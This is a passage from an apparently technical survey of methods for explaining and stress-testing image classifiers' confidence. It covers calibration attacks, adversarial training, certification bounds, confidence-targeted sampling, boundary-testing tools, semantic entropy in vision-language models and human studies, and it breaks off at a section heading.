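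The competency score may also be less dependable. In their earlier paper, Pohland and Tomlin tested it on a third dataset of outdoor scenes in a park. It was excellent at recognising unfamiliar parts of the park, but little better than chance at separating correct from incorrect predictions in familiar areas. When one correct prediction was compared with one incorrect prediction, the correct one had the higher competency score about 58% of the time, compared with 67% for the top probability. The later study of altered images did not include the park.

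Real photographs often have several problems at once. A dog may be in shadow, partly behind a fence and in front of an unusual background. A search can raise the classifier's confidence by correcting only the problem that is easiest for the generator to change, and the result will not reveal the other causes. Each image in the planted-defect experiments had one cause of low confidence, so these experiments do not show which cause a search would correct when an image has several.

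Another obstacle has been that many counterfactual methods need a generator trained for each dataset and a great deal of computation, which limits their use on high-resolution images (Zeid and Bender, 2026). Zeid and Bender's method, SCE-LITE-HQ, searches the latent space of large pretrained generators without retraining them. With such generators, researchers could repeat the planted-defect experiment on natural photographs. They would darken a clear picture, search from the dark version for an image that the classifier predicts with more confidence, and compare the result with the original.

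## Experiments that change confidence by altering pixels directly

A search through a generator's latent codes usually changes something a person can name, such as the loop of a 9. Experiments without a generator alter every pixel slightly and, in the most relevant cases, keep the predicted class the same. They show how far a classifier's confidence can move without a nameable change to the image. If such slight alterations can halve the confidence, then a similar drop after a latent search is weak evidence that the visible difference caused it.

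Most of these experiments use pixel values from 0 to 1 and limit how much each value may change. A limit of 8/255, or 0.031, is eight steps on a 256-level brightness scale. Changes this small can have a large combined effect. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose raising any one of them by a full unit would move the gap between the two leading logits by 0.001, up for some values and down for others. Changing every value by 0.031 in the direction that narrows the gap would narrow it by about 4.7, enough to take a two-class prediction from 99% confidence to a tie. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the gap by about 0.01.

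### Changing the confidence but not the label

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) lowered confidence in correct predictions and raised it in wrong ones, without changing any predicted label. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) credits them with first drawing attention to this problem, and studies lowering and raising confidence separately. Its search for lower confidence reduces the margin between the two highest probabilities, and its search for higher confidence raises the top probability. Both searches reject any change that would alter the predicted class, and neither optimises entropy.

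The main tests used two kinds of classifier, a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer, with 500 images from each of three datasets: CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) and German traffic signs. Each pixel value could change by at most 0.05, and each search could try up to 1,000 changes. The table gives the average top probability.

| Dataset | Classifier | Original images | After lowering | After raising |
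|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 0.916 | 0.465 | 0.996 |
| | Vision Transformer | 0.882 | 0.404 | 0.974 |
| Caltech-101 | ResNet-50 | 0.936 | 0.605 | 0.992 |
| | Vision Transformer | 0.825 | 0.536 | 0.881 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-50 | 0.980 | 0.591 | 0.998 |
| | Vision Transformer | 0.922 | 0.498 | 0.976 |

Accuracy stayed the same because the predicted labels didn't change. When the search lowered confidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy for the ResNet on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.052 to 0.540. Raising confidence had a smaller effect because the classifiers were already confident about most images.

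Raising confidence also took more attempts than lowering it. For CIFAR-100 images on which the ResNet was about 90% confident, lowering confidence by ten percentage points took an average of 8.5 trial changes, and raising it to about 99% took 36.5. The softmax explains much of this difference. Going from 90% to 80% shifts the log-odds of the top class by 0.81, while going from 90% to 99% shifts them by 2.40, three times as far. From 80%, the downward and upward shifts are 0.54 and 0.81, and the searches took 6.5 and 9.8 trials, almost the same ratio. The softmax cannot explain the results for the Vision Transformer, where lowering confidence from 90% took 20 trials and raising it took 884.

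These searches use a fixed limit instead of a distance penalty, so they avoid the stall that affects CLUE when its entropy term is reversed.

Two common checks would not reliably reveal the changes. For images whose confidence had changed by at least 10%, Obadinma and colleagues found that heat maps of the regions that most influenced the ResNet's prediction looked almost the same before and after. Programs that detect ordinary adversarial images also did worse on images altered to change confidence. On CIFAR-100, one detector's score fell from 90.1 to 54.2 for images with lowered confidence, where 50 is chance, although another still scored 90.2.

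Later studies find similar weaknesses in other kinds of model. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports that small perturbations of MNIST digits substantially shifted the predictive entropy of a Bayesian network, which averages over many possible sets of weights. The network had only two hidden layers of ten neurons. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text. Attacks that aimed only for a wrong label also lowered the entropy on most of 16 datasets, so CLIP became more confident as it became less accurate. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), perturbing images changed a model's confidence without changing any of its written answer. None of the confidence measures it tested was both informative and robust.

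### The effect of adversarial training

Adversarial training, the standard defence against altered images, trains a classifier on images perturbed to cause errors. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, measured how far pixel changes could still move the entropy of 23 adversarially trained classifiers. For each of 8,000 images per dataset, they searched for the lowest and highest entropy within the limit on pixel changes and recorded the difference. The searches optimised cross-entropy as a substitute for entropy, towards the predicted class to lower entropy and towards equal probabilities for all classes to raise it. The searches allowed the predicted label to change.

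On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, the average difference was between 0.34 and 0.92 nats for 14 of the 15 classifiers, or 15% to 40% of the maximum possible entropy. Ledda and colleagues consider the result for the other classifier unreliable, because its architecture can prevent the search from getting useful gradients. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, the difference was between 1.35 and 2.27 nats, or 20% to 33% of the maximum. Entropy can therefore change considerably without a visible cause, even in classifiers trained for robustness.

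Their theory suggests why adversarial training should help at all. Suppose that an image truly belongs to class A with probability z and to class B otherwise. With unlimited data, ordinary training leads to a predicted probability of z. Adversarial training leads instead to

α = z − β(2z − 1),

where β measures how far an attack can move the probability. For z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the prediction is 0.82, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.47 nats. The classifier becomes less confident, so an entropy-lowering search has further to go. An entropy-raising search also has more difficulty, because adversarial training makes it harder to reach the boundary between the classes, where entropy is highest. The derivation covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an ideal balance between attack and defence.

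A small entropy range is not always a good sign. One CIFAR-10 classifier had the smallest reliable range, 0.34 nats, but ranked only 13th of the 15 classifiers for accuracy under attack. Its entropy was already high on most images. A useless classifier that gave every class an equal probability for every image would have a range of zero.

Ledda and colleagues did not include ordinarily trained classifiers in these measurements, so their figures do not show how much adversarial training reduced the range. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks*, directly compare the two kinds of training, but for calibration error instead of entropy. Their searches kept the label fixed and changed the probability of the predicted class, with a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

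| Dataset | Training | Error on original images | Confidence lowered | Confidence raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.031 | 0.119 | 0.052 |
| | Adversarial | 0.207 | 0.256 | 0.119 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.037 | 0.252 | 0.237 |
| | Adversarial | 0.090 | 0.135 | 0.009 |

Adversarial training made the calibration error much less sensitive to lowered confidence, but increased it on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained classifier was worse calibrated on original images than the ordinary classifier was on altered ones. Raising its confidence improved its calibration, as one would expect if adversarial training had made it underconfident.

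The benefit of adversarial training also varies by dataset. Obadinma and colleagues tested an attack that lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones. On Caltech-101, adversarial training reduced the ResNet's calibration error under this attack from 0.397 to 0.079. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the error only from 0.606 to 0.431, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88% to 79%. Temperature scaling did not protect against the attack.

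Entropy is even less dependable for unfamiliar images. Ledda and colleagues gave six robust CIFAR-10 classifiers images from classes they had never seen, and tested whether entropy separated these from familiar images. Before any perturbation, a new-class image had higher entropy than a familiar one in about 82% to 84% of comparisons. After a search lowered the entropy of the new images, the figure fell to between 64% and 68% for five of the classifiers and to 35% for the sixth, which was therefore usually more confident about the new classes than about the ones it had learned. A 2026 journal version by Ledda, Angioni and colleagues adds a model that labels every pixel of a photograph.

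### What certification guarantees

A classifier that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one, so researchers use certification to put a mathematical bound on the worst case. Emde and colleagues start with a smoothed classifier, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and combines the predictions. Earlier work had shown how to calculate a radius around each image within which the smoothed prediction cannot change, and lower and upper limits on its confidence.

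Emde and colleagues use these limits to calculate the worst possible Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 for a correct prediction, 0 for a wrong one). The worst case occurs when every correct prediction has its lowest possible confidence and every wrong one its highest. Suppose one correct prediction could have a confidence between 0.70 and 0.95, and one wrong prediction between 0.40 and 0.60. The worst score is then (0.30² + 0.60²)/2 = 0.225, and no perturbation within the radius can produce a higher one.

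The worst calibration error is harder to find because it depends on how images are grouped by confidence, and a tiny change can move an image into a different group. Emde and colleagues therefore use a numerical solver, which may miss the true maximum, so they call the result approximate. On CIFAR-10, the approximate worst-case error for adversarially trained models was 0.109 at a radius of 0.05 and 0.564 at a radius of 1. Further training on images chosen to damage calibration reduced these errors to 0.100 and 0.471. On ImageNet, the improvement was only one or two percentage points.

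These results have little bearing on latent searches. They concern the smoothed classifier, and they limit errors across a set of images, not the entropy of one photograph. The radius is also small. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so turning one pixel in a greyscale image from black to white is a distance of 1. Closing the loop of a digit might turn ten pixels white, a distance of about 3.2.

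*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for smoothing. It computes a bound for each group of images with similar confidence by adding the observed calibration error, a margin for the limited number of images, and the radius multiplied by the largest local gradient of confidence. On eight medical datasets where the test images resembled the calibration images, the bound held for about 90% to 99% of the groups. It held less often on three datasets where the test and calibration images differed, and for one classifier it held for only 23% to 57% of the groups.

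The bound can fail even without such a difference, because a local gradient only approximates what happens elsewhere within the radius. This is a particular concern where confidence levels off near certainty, because the gradient there is tiny but a large enough perturbation could still lower confidence considerably.

### Realistic changes without a generator

Schut, Key and colleagues (2021) argue in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* that pixel changes can produce meaningful images if the classifier is an ensemble. They reason that low epistemic uncertainty should make an image realistic, that low aleatoric uncertainty should make it unambiguous, and that an ensemble's total entropy is low only when both are low.

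If a search uses five networks to turn a 9 into a 4, pixel noise that exploits one network might raise that network's probability of 4 to 0.99 but leave the other four at 0.05, giving an average of only 0.24. Opening the loop of the 9 could raise all five to 0.95, so a search that requires a high average would favour that change.

Schut and colleagues minimise cross-entropy to a chosen new class rather than entropy itself. They show that an image with the lowest possible cross-entropy also has the lowest possible entropy, since both are zero when the new class has all the probability. Entropy can still be high along the way, because a 9 that gradually becomes a 4 must pass through a point where the two classes are equally likely. At each step, the algorithm changes the one pixel with the most influence on the objective, and it stops when the average probability of the new class is high enough.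 They also trained the networks on adversarial images to make them less sensitive to noise.

The experiment compared the method with the adversarial attack it is based on and with an earlier counterfactual method that uses an autoencoder. The realism score was the error of an autoencoder trained on the new class, divided by the error of one trained on the original class. A score below 1 means the image looks more like the new class than the original class by this measure. The table gives averages for 100 test cases, repeated ten times.

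| Dataset | Adversarial attack | Autoencoder method | Schut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| Breast cancer | 1.06 | 2.81 | 0.89 |
| Boston housing | 1.50 | 2.55 | 0.85 |

The new method had the best score on all three datasets, but the digits it produced were only slightly closer to the new class than to the old one. It also changed the digits more than twice as much as the adversarial attack did. Realism improved as the ensemble grew to about ten networks, then levelled off. Adversarial training improved realism further but increased the number of changes.

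The evidence is limited to images of digits and two tabular datasets, and no people judged the results. Changing one pixel at a time left the digits with visibly uneven strokes. Autoencoder-based scores can also measure realism poorly. Schut and colleagues rejected a second such score because it barely distinguished real data from junk.

Like Clarity, the method explains its own ensemble rather than an existing single classifier. It also does not work in reverse, because raising an ensemble's total entropy rewards disagreement between networks, which is likely to produce strange images instead of ambiguous ones. To find a realistic ambiguous digit, a search would have to raise the average entropy of the individual networks while keeping their disagreement low.

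### Testing latent searches on other classifiers

A generator rules out most arbitrary pixel noise, but it may still allow small changes in texture, contrast or edges that happen to exploit one classifier's weaknesses. A generator with a large code, such as a diffusion model's initial noise, probably allows more of these changes. A search might also make an obvious change, such as closing the loop of a 9, while a faint change in the background causes most of the fall in entropy.

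One control is to give the same images to separately trained classifiers that were not used in the search. In the earlier invented run, the search lowered the prediction entropy for a 9 by 0.65 nats relative to its reconstruction. If entropy fell by an average of 0.55 nats between the same two images across five other classifiers, the search probably found a change that digit classifiers generally respond to. If the average fall was 0.05 nats, the search probably exploited a peculiarity of the first classifier.

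Partial transfer is harder to interpret, because invisible changes also transfer between classifiers. When Obadinma and colleagues altered CIFAR-100 images to lower the Vision Transformer's confidence, its average top probability fell by 0.48. The same images lowered the ResNet's average by 0.14, and a version of the attack that used gradients lowered the ResNet's average by 0.19. A latent search should therefore be compared with a pixel search run on the same photographs and scored by the same classifiers. If the latent changes transfer no better than the pixel changes, there is little reason to think the visible feature caused the change in confidence.

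A change in confidence may fail to transfer to other classifiers even when a visible feature caused it. One hospital's classifier may have learned to rely on a ruler that appears in its training photographs, while classifiers from other hospitals may ignore it. Removing the ruler would then change only the first classifier's confidence, even though the ruler is what the researcher needed to find. Retraining the same architecture on the same data from different random starting weights would help, since those copies would probably learn to use the ruler too. But classifiers that share training data can also share a weakness, so good transfer only makes a visible feature a more plausible cause, and it does not identify which of several changed features was responsible.

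## Surveys of the images on which a classifier is confident or unsure

A search from one photograph returns the image with the lowest or highest entropy that it could reach at an acceptable distance. A survey instead collects many images on which the classifier has a given level of confidence, so that a researcher can count how often a feature appears among them.

Suppose that in a survey, 70 of 100 handwritten 9s on which a classifier is unsure have a gap in the loop, compared with 5 of 100 on which it is confident. Gaps would then be typical of the unsure digits, which no single search could establish. If 60 digits in each group had thick strokes, thick strokes would not distinguish the two groups.

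These counts do not show why the classifier is unsure about one particular 9. That digit may be among the 30 without a gap, or it may have a gap but be hard to classify because of an odd slant. The classifier may also be confident about most 9s with a gap. If it is unsure about 1% of all 9s, the same figures imply that it is confident about 88% of those with a gap. A researcher still has to edit a photograph to find out why the classifier is unsure about it.

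### Sampling images at a stated confidence

*BAYES-TREX* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to sample images for which a classifier gives chosen probabilities, such as 0.5 for the digit 4 and 0.5 for the digit 9. These probabilities fix the entropy at 0.69 nats, but they are a more specific target than the entropy alone, which many other sets of probabilities would also match.

The method starts with a prior, a probability distribution over latent codes. For a VAE or GAN this is usually a bell curve in every dimension, so codes near the centre are the most likely. The prior steers the sampler away from strange images that happen to meet the target. In *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, Suhail, Khaparde and Sethi (2025) instead look for images that a classifier labels confidently although they differ from its training data.

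Almost no code produces exactly the target probabilities, so a sampler that accepted only exact matches would have nothing to guide it. Bayes-TrEx therefore gives partial credit to near misses, using a second bell curve with a width σ of 0.05 around the target. The probability of a code z is then proportional to

exp(−‖z‖²/2) × exp(−Σᵢ (fᵢ − pᵢ)²/2σ²),

where fᵢ is the classifier's probability for class i on the image G(z), and pᵢ is the target. With a target of 0.5 and 0.5, an image with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 gets 37% of the credit for a perfect match. An image with 0.6 and 0.4 gets about 2%, and one with 0.7 and 0.3 gets practically none. For common targets such as a two-way tie, the method uses a shorter version of the second factor, which stays manageable when there are many classes.

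A Markov chain then draws the sample:

1. Start from a random code.
2. Propose a new code near the current one.
3. Compare the formula's value for the two codes.
4. Move if the new value is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old one.
5. Repeat, recording the current code each time.

Over a long run, the chain visits codes in proportion to the formula's value, so it produces a sample of images rather than a single best one. For digits, Booth and colleagues used a version that uses gradients to propose longer moves. They drew 2,000 samples for each target, which took about 40 minutes at 1.18 seconds per step.

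The formula's negative logarithm is closely related to the loss in an image search. It is ‖z‖²/2 plus a penalty for missing the target, but the distance is measured from the centre of the latent space instead of from a photograph. Centring the prior on a photograph's own latent code would make the method survey images near that photograph. This could show whether the image returned by a single search is typical of the nearby images at that confidence. Neither Bayes-TrEx nor its forerunner tests this variant.

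### How closely the samples meet their targets

The earlier paper *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks* (Booth, Shah and colleagues, 2020) included a test on pictures determined by three known factors: the width and height of a rectangle and the height of a triangle on top. Wide pictures looked like houses and tall, narrow ones like rockets. When the target was an even split between house and rocket, the classifier's average confidence on the samples was 51.0%. Most of these samples either had proportions between those of a house and a rocket or had an extreme size, such as a very low rectangle. A search starting from one picture would probably have found only one of these two kinds of low-confidence picture.

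The early method was less accurate on MNIST. For an even split between 1 and 7, the probabilities of VAE samples missed their targets by an average of 6.2 percentage points per class. Over ten classes, about 31% of the total probability was misplaced. Bayes-TrEx came much closer, as the table shows. The clothing pictures are from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images in ten classes, and the rendered scenes are from CLEVR, which contains simple geometric objects.

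| Images | Target | Average result | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 at 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Digits | 1 and 7 at 0.5 each | 0.49, 0.49 | 0.02, 0.03 |
| Digits | 8 at 0.6, 9 at 0.4 | 0.58, 0.37 | 0.04, 0.04 |
| Clothing | T-shirt and dress at 0.5 each | 0.48, 0.48 | 0.02, 0.02 |
| Rendered scenes | Two blue spheres at 1 | 0.89 | 0.25 |

A series of target probabilities can show how a feature changes with confidence. As the target moved from full confidence in an 8 to full confidence in a 9, the lower loop generally shrank into a single stroke. In the series between T-shirts and trousers, two separate legs appeared even when the target probability of trousers was only 0.1.

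Sampling also found kinds of ambiguity that were missing from the test data. Booth and colleagues found ambiguous digits for 38 of the 45 possible pairs of classes, but none for some dissimilar pairs, such as 0 and 7. The 10,000 MNIST test images contained only 12 ambiguous digits, covering ten pairs.

Nearly all these ambiguous digits came from a VAE. The sampler rarely found any with a GAN, which makes sharper images. Booth and colleagues then trained another classifier to be unsure between each digit and the next. With this classifier and the same GAN, the sampler found ambiguous images for all ten pairs, so they concluded that the original classifier rarely gives ambiguous predictions on sharp, realistic digits. However, the new classifier was unsure about almost every image, so the test shows only that the sampler can find ambiguous GAN images when they are plentiful, not that it would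 find rare ones. The choice of generator also affects which features look typical of low confidence. If a VAE blurs everything it makes, blur will be common among the low-confidence images whether or not it affects the classifier.

### Confident errors and unfamiliar classes

To find confident errors, Booth and colleagues trained a GAN on every digit except one and sampled images that the classifier confidently assigned to the missing class, so every such prediction was wrong. The classifier mistook some thin 8s for 1s and certain styles of 6 and 9 for 4s. In the clothing images, it mistook chunky shoes for bags. The ordinary test set was a poor source of confident errors, because 60 of the 84 digits that the classifier seemed to get wrong with at least 85% confidence were mislabelled.

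A survey can find an image that a classifier misjudges, and editing that image can then identify the cause. In one survey, the classifier was 97.1% confident that a rendered scene contained one sphere, although the scene contained only cubes and cylinders. A heat map highlighted a small red cylinder, and when the researchers removed the cylinder, the confidence fell to 0.1%.

The method can also sample from classes that the classifier was not trained on. A classifier trained on cubes but not cones confidently labelled cones as cubes. Another classifier labelled some bags as ankle boots, an error that never occurred in the test set.

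Another experiment compared two classifiers trained to read house numbers and then applied to MNIST. One had also been adapted to unlabelled MNIST digits, which raised its overall accuracy from 61% to 71%. But on images sampled for high confidence, the adapted classifier was right 72% of the time, compared with 80% for the unadapted one. Booth and colleagues take this as a sign of overconfidence. They labelled only 100 images per classifier, so the eight-point gap could be due to chance.

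Bayes-TrEx works only with small latent codes, because Markov chains explore large latent spaces poorly. It also does not estimate how much of the target region the chain has covered, so if a feature is missing from the sample, that is weak evidence that it never occurs in the region.

### A generator that takes confidence as an input

*Explaining an image classifier with a generative model conditioned by uncertainty* (Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed, 2024) trains a GAN to generate images from random noise, a class and the top probability the classifier should give the image. During training, a second network scores how realistic the combination of image, class and top probability is, by comparison with real images and the classifier's actual top probabilities for them.

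The trained generator can produce a range of images on which the classifier is unsure if the top probability is fixed at a low value and the noise is varied. Lowering the top probability while keeping the noise fixed gives a version of the same image on which the classifier is less confident. This second use resembles a search that raises entropy, but it needs no optimisation after training. Applying it to a real photograph would first require inverting the generator.

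Le Coz and colleagues tested the generator on clean MNIST digits and on a version in which they had added blur or noise to a random half of the images. The digits the classifier was less certain about had odder shapes, more noise and more blur. Blur and noise are plausible causes of the uncertainty, because the classifier's accuracy was 93.2% on the altered dataset and 98.5% on the clean one.

The method learns which features accompany low confidence, but those features may not cause it. For example, if the training digits the classifier was unsure about tended to lean to the right, the generator could make a digit lean when asked for a less certain version, even if the lean did not affect the classifier's confidence.

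The generated images also matched the target confidence only loosely. Images generated for a top probability of 1 usually came close to it, but those generated for 0.7 varied widely. The training never runs the classifier on the generated images, and Le Coz and colleagues suggest an extra loss term to enforce the target. They also warn that the top probability may be poorly calibrated and may carry too little information, since it does not show how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Giving the generator the full set of probabilities would supply that information.

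### Boundary tests in software engineering

Software engineers often test a program with inputs at the limits of the allowed range, where errors are most likely. The equivalent for a classifier is an image near the boundary between two classes. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) introduces Mimicry, a tool that generates such images.

Mimicry uses StyleGAN, a GAN whose code has separate layers for coarse shape, texture and colour. It generates an image that the classifier labels correctly and checks which class ranks second. It then generates an image of that second class and mixes the two codes, with a separate mixing weight for each layer. An evolutionary search adjusts the weights to minimise

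|p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the original class and the second-ranked class. A second objective rewards combinations of weights that differ from earlier ones.

This score differs from entropy because it is zero for any exact tie, whether the even split is between two classes (entropy of 0.69 nats) or among ten (2.30 nats). Mimicry mostly kept to its intended pair of classes. The original class dropped out of the top two for at most 1% of its images on four datasets and for 7% on ten ImageNet classes. For Sinvad, an older tool that searches a VAE's codes, the share was 30% on CIFAR-10 and 59% on ImageNet.

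Weißl and colleagues also asked about 20 people per dataset which classes they recognised in the images. The table gives the percentages for Mimicry. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Original class | Second class | Either of the two | Any listed class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46 | 42 | 88 | 97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 42 | 28 | 70 | 94 |
| SVHN | 24 | 33 | 57 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 47 | 9 | 56 | 80 |
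| ImageNet, ten classes | 19 | 6 | 25 | 71 |

The last column shows the validity rate, which was higher than Sinvad's on every dataset, though only slightly on ImageNet (71.1% compared with 70.7%). But a valid image may not be ambiguous in the intended way. On ImageNet, people recognised one of the two intended classes only a quarter of the time. So when the classifier scores two classes almost equally, people may call the object something else.

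Images can become more recognisable if the generator stays closer to its average. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied this adjustment, known as truncation, which replaces a code w with

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),

where w̄ is the average code. With ψ = 1 the code stays the same, and a smaller ψ gives a more typical image. At each setting, the researchers collected 25 generated images that the classifier mislabelled. Two people then judged whether each was a valid example of its original class, and only valid images counted as faults.

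| Dataset | Setting | Starting codes used | Valid faults out of 25 | Valid faults per 100 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No truncation | 504 | 11 | 2.2 |
| | ψ = 0.6 | 455 | 20 | 4.4 |
| | Adaptive | 161 | 15 | 9.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No truncation | 431 | 23 | 5.3 |
| | ψ = 0.6 | 392 | 24 | 6.1 |
| | Adaptive | 169 | 22 | 13.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | No truncation | 275 | 13 | 4.7 |
| | ψ = 0.6 | 158 | 17 | 10.7 |
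| | Adaptive | 255 | 13 | 5.1 |

The adaptive setting lowers ψ for each code only until the starting image is acceptable. It used far fewer codes on the first two datasets but gave little benefit on CIFAR-10. All these settings mix codes from two classes, as Mimicry does. Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering ψ until the label changed, without mixing codes. This produced 25 valid faults from only 93 codes on Fashion-MNIST. With 25 images per setting, one image changes a validity rate by four percentage points, so small differences between settings are unreliable.

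Truncation can bias a survey because it makes the images less varied and removes unusual ones by design. If slanted digits are far from the average code, a strongly truncated sample will contain few of them, and slant will seem less common among uncertain images than it is.

Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, start from real images instead. Their tool, LATTE, encodes an image and moves its code towards that of a real image from another class, by default 30% of the way. It then replaces the result with the nearest codes its VAE has learned and decodes them. Repeating this with many target images explores many directions around one starting image.

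An entropy map motivated the design. It arranges the codes of 8s and 9s in two dimensions and colours each location by the classifier's entropy. Entropy is close to zero inside each cluster and high between clusters, as in the map that Antorán and colleagues made for CLUE. LATTE does not optimise entropy, but on MNIST its images tended to have higher entropy than those of Sinvad and Mimicry.

In one experiment, LATTE generated 10,000 images per dataset. Two classifiers disagreed about the label of 2,756 images for MNIST, 4,726 for Fashion-MNIST and 4,991 for SVHN. The best competing tool produced 718, 2,696 and 2,463 disagreements.

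In another comparison, a failure was any image that the classifier labelled differently from the starting image. LATTE produced more failures than Mimicry on all six classifiers, for example 2,982 compared with 2,451 on one MNIST network. These counts are less clear than the counts of disagreements. The paper does not state whether they are totals or averages per starting image, and for another MNIST network it gives 2,875 failures in a table but over 4,300 in the text for the same setting.

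The classifier may also be right to change its label, for example if LATTE moves a 4 far enough towards a 9. Duan and colleagues used a separate vision network to measure how far each image had drifted from its original, but did not ask people to check the images. They found less drift with LATTE than with Sinvad or Mimicry. Low drift makes a change in the true class less likely but does not rule it out, because closing the small gap at the top of a 4 can turn it into a 9.

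### Common features and overconfidence

Inês Gomes of the University of Porto and her collaborators have studied what uncertain images have in common and how classifiers respond to ambiguity. In *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity* (Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues, 2024), they trained a GAN to produce realistic images to which a two-class classifier gives a probability near 0.5. They kept only images with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, or an entropy of at least 0.67 nats. They grouped these images by the features in the classifier's second-to-last layer and displayed the most central image of each group.

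In the clearest case, which involved 7s and 1s, all the central images lacked part of the top of the 7. Gomes and colleagues suggest that this gap is characteristic of the classifier's low-confidence images. That is plausible, but an image halfway between a 7 and a 1 would probably lack part of the top stroke anyway. To show that the gap matters, a researcher would need to know how common it is among confident 7s and what effect filling it in has.

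The filter also removed an average of 86% of the 15,000 images generated for each classifier, and the remaining images were much less realistic, as measured by FID. Some of the features they share may therefore come from faults in the generator.

In *Hubris Benchmarking with AmbiGANs*, Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues trained a GAN to generate images that would be ambiguous to classifiers in general, aiming for an average prediction close to 0.5 across 50 varied classifiers. They then measured how far other classifiers' predictions on these images were from 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1 that they call hubris. The images showed digits that looked partway between an 8 and a 9, clothes between a dress and a T-shirt, and chest X-rays between healthy lungs and pneumonia.

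ConvNeXt was on average 3% more accurate than a Vision Transformer on the ordinary images, but its hubris was about ten percentage points higher. Hekler and colleagues found ConvNeXt underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The two studies trained it for different tasks, but together they suggest that calibration on ordinary images poorly predicts confidence on ambiguous ones. *Examining Neural Network Behavior at the Classification Boundary* likewise reports that networks with equal accuracy on MNIST behave differently on generated images between two digits.

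An image can average 0.5 without being ambiguous, because half the classifiers may give it a probability of 0 and the other half 1. High hubris on such an image would only mean that another classifier also gave a probability near 0 or 1. Requiring each of the 50 predictions to be near 0.5 would exclude these images.

A research poster, *Interpretable Generative Stress Testing* (Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues), extends the work to photographs and more than two classes. It steers the denoising steps of Stable Diffusion towards images that the classifier scores equally for two chosen classes, such as golden retriever and Labrador. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even split between the two to the classifier's probabilities. The divergence is 0.11 if the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.48 and 0.42, and 0.52 if it gives them 0.10 and 0.88. Unlike entropy, this measure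 favours ambiguity between two particular classes. The poster leaves open whether images near a boundary are ambiguous, unfamiliar, noisy or simply hard.

### Entropy in vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images in free-form text, so they have no fixed list of classes over which to compute entropy. A common substitute is semantic entropy. The model answers the same question several times with some randomness, and a program groups the answers by meaning. If a share wₖ of the answers falls into group k, the semantic entropy is −Σₖ wₖ ln wₖ.

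Semantic entropy uses the same formula as class entropy, but a classifier computes its probabilities in a single pass, whereas semantic entropy is estimated from a handful of answers. The estimate also depends on how much randomness the model uses and how the program groups the answers. If ten answers all mean "pouch", the estimate is zero, even if the model would have produced "bag" on the eleventh attempt.

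In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether semantic entropy detects visual ambiguity. They took misleading images that a model had described wrongly and grouped them by how confident the model's internal representation of the image was. Semantic entropy was high when the representation was uncertain and low when it was confident, although the answers were wrong in both cases. A confident representation in effect fixed one interpretation before the model began to answer, so repeated answers hardly varied.

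Their alternative, visual semantic entropy, adds slight noise to the image before each answer and leaves the question unchanged. It then computes

Σ wₖ wₗ d(k, l)

over all pairs of different groups, where d is the difference in meaning between their most representative answers. Despite the name, this is a measure of spread and not an entropy. Suppose six answers say "pouch", three "bag" and one "pocket". The semantic entropy is 0.90 nats, however similar those meanings are. The new score is 0.54 if every difference is 1, but only 0.11 if every difference is 0.2.

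Huy and colleagues measured how often a wrong answer got a higher uncertainty score than a correct one, where chance is 50%. They used open models with four to eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards. On one set of misleading images, the new score raised this rate from 53.5% to 65.0% for Qwen2.5-VL, but only from 66.0% to 66.5% for Gemma 3. On another set, it raised the rate from 72.8% to 82.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 70.0% to 77.6% for Gemma 3.

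Part of the improvement may have little to do with the ambiguous object. In a test of Qwen2.5-VL on ordinary photographs, the score was 71.1% without noise, 79.1% with noise only on the objects mentioned in the question and answers, and 75.2% with noise only on the rest of the image. Noise away from those objects thus raised the score about half as much as noise on them, so some of the score probably reflects a general sensitivity to small changes in the image.

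## Experiments with human observers

Researchers have asked whether seeing an altered image helps a person predict when the classifier will be confident, and whether people and the classifier find the same images ambiguous. The two answers can differ. Suppose a digit classifier is unsure about every 7 with a crossbar because its training data contained none. A person who sees a search remove the crossbar may learn to predict this uncertainty without doubting that the digit is a 7.

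### Predicting when a model will be certain

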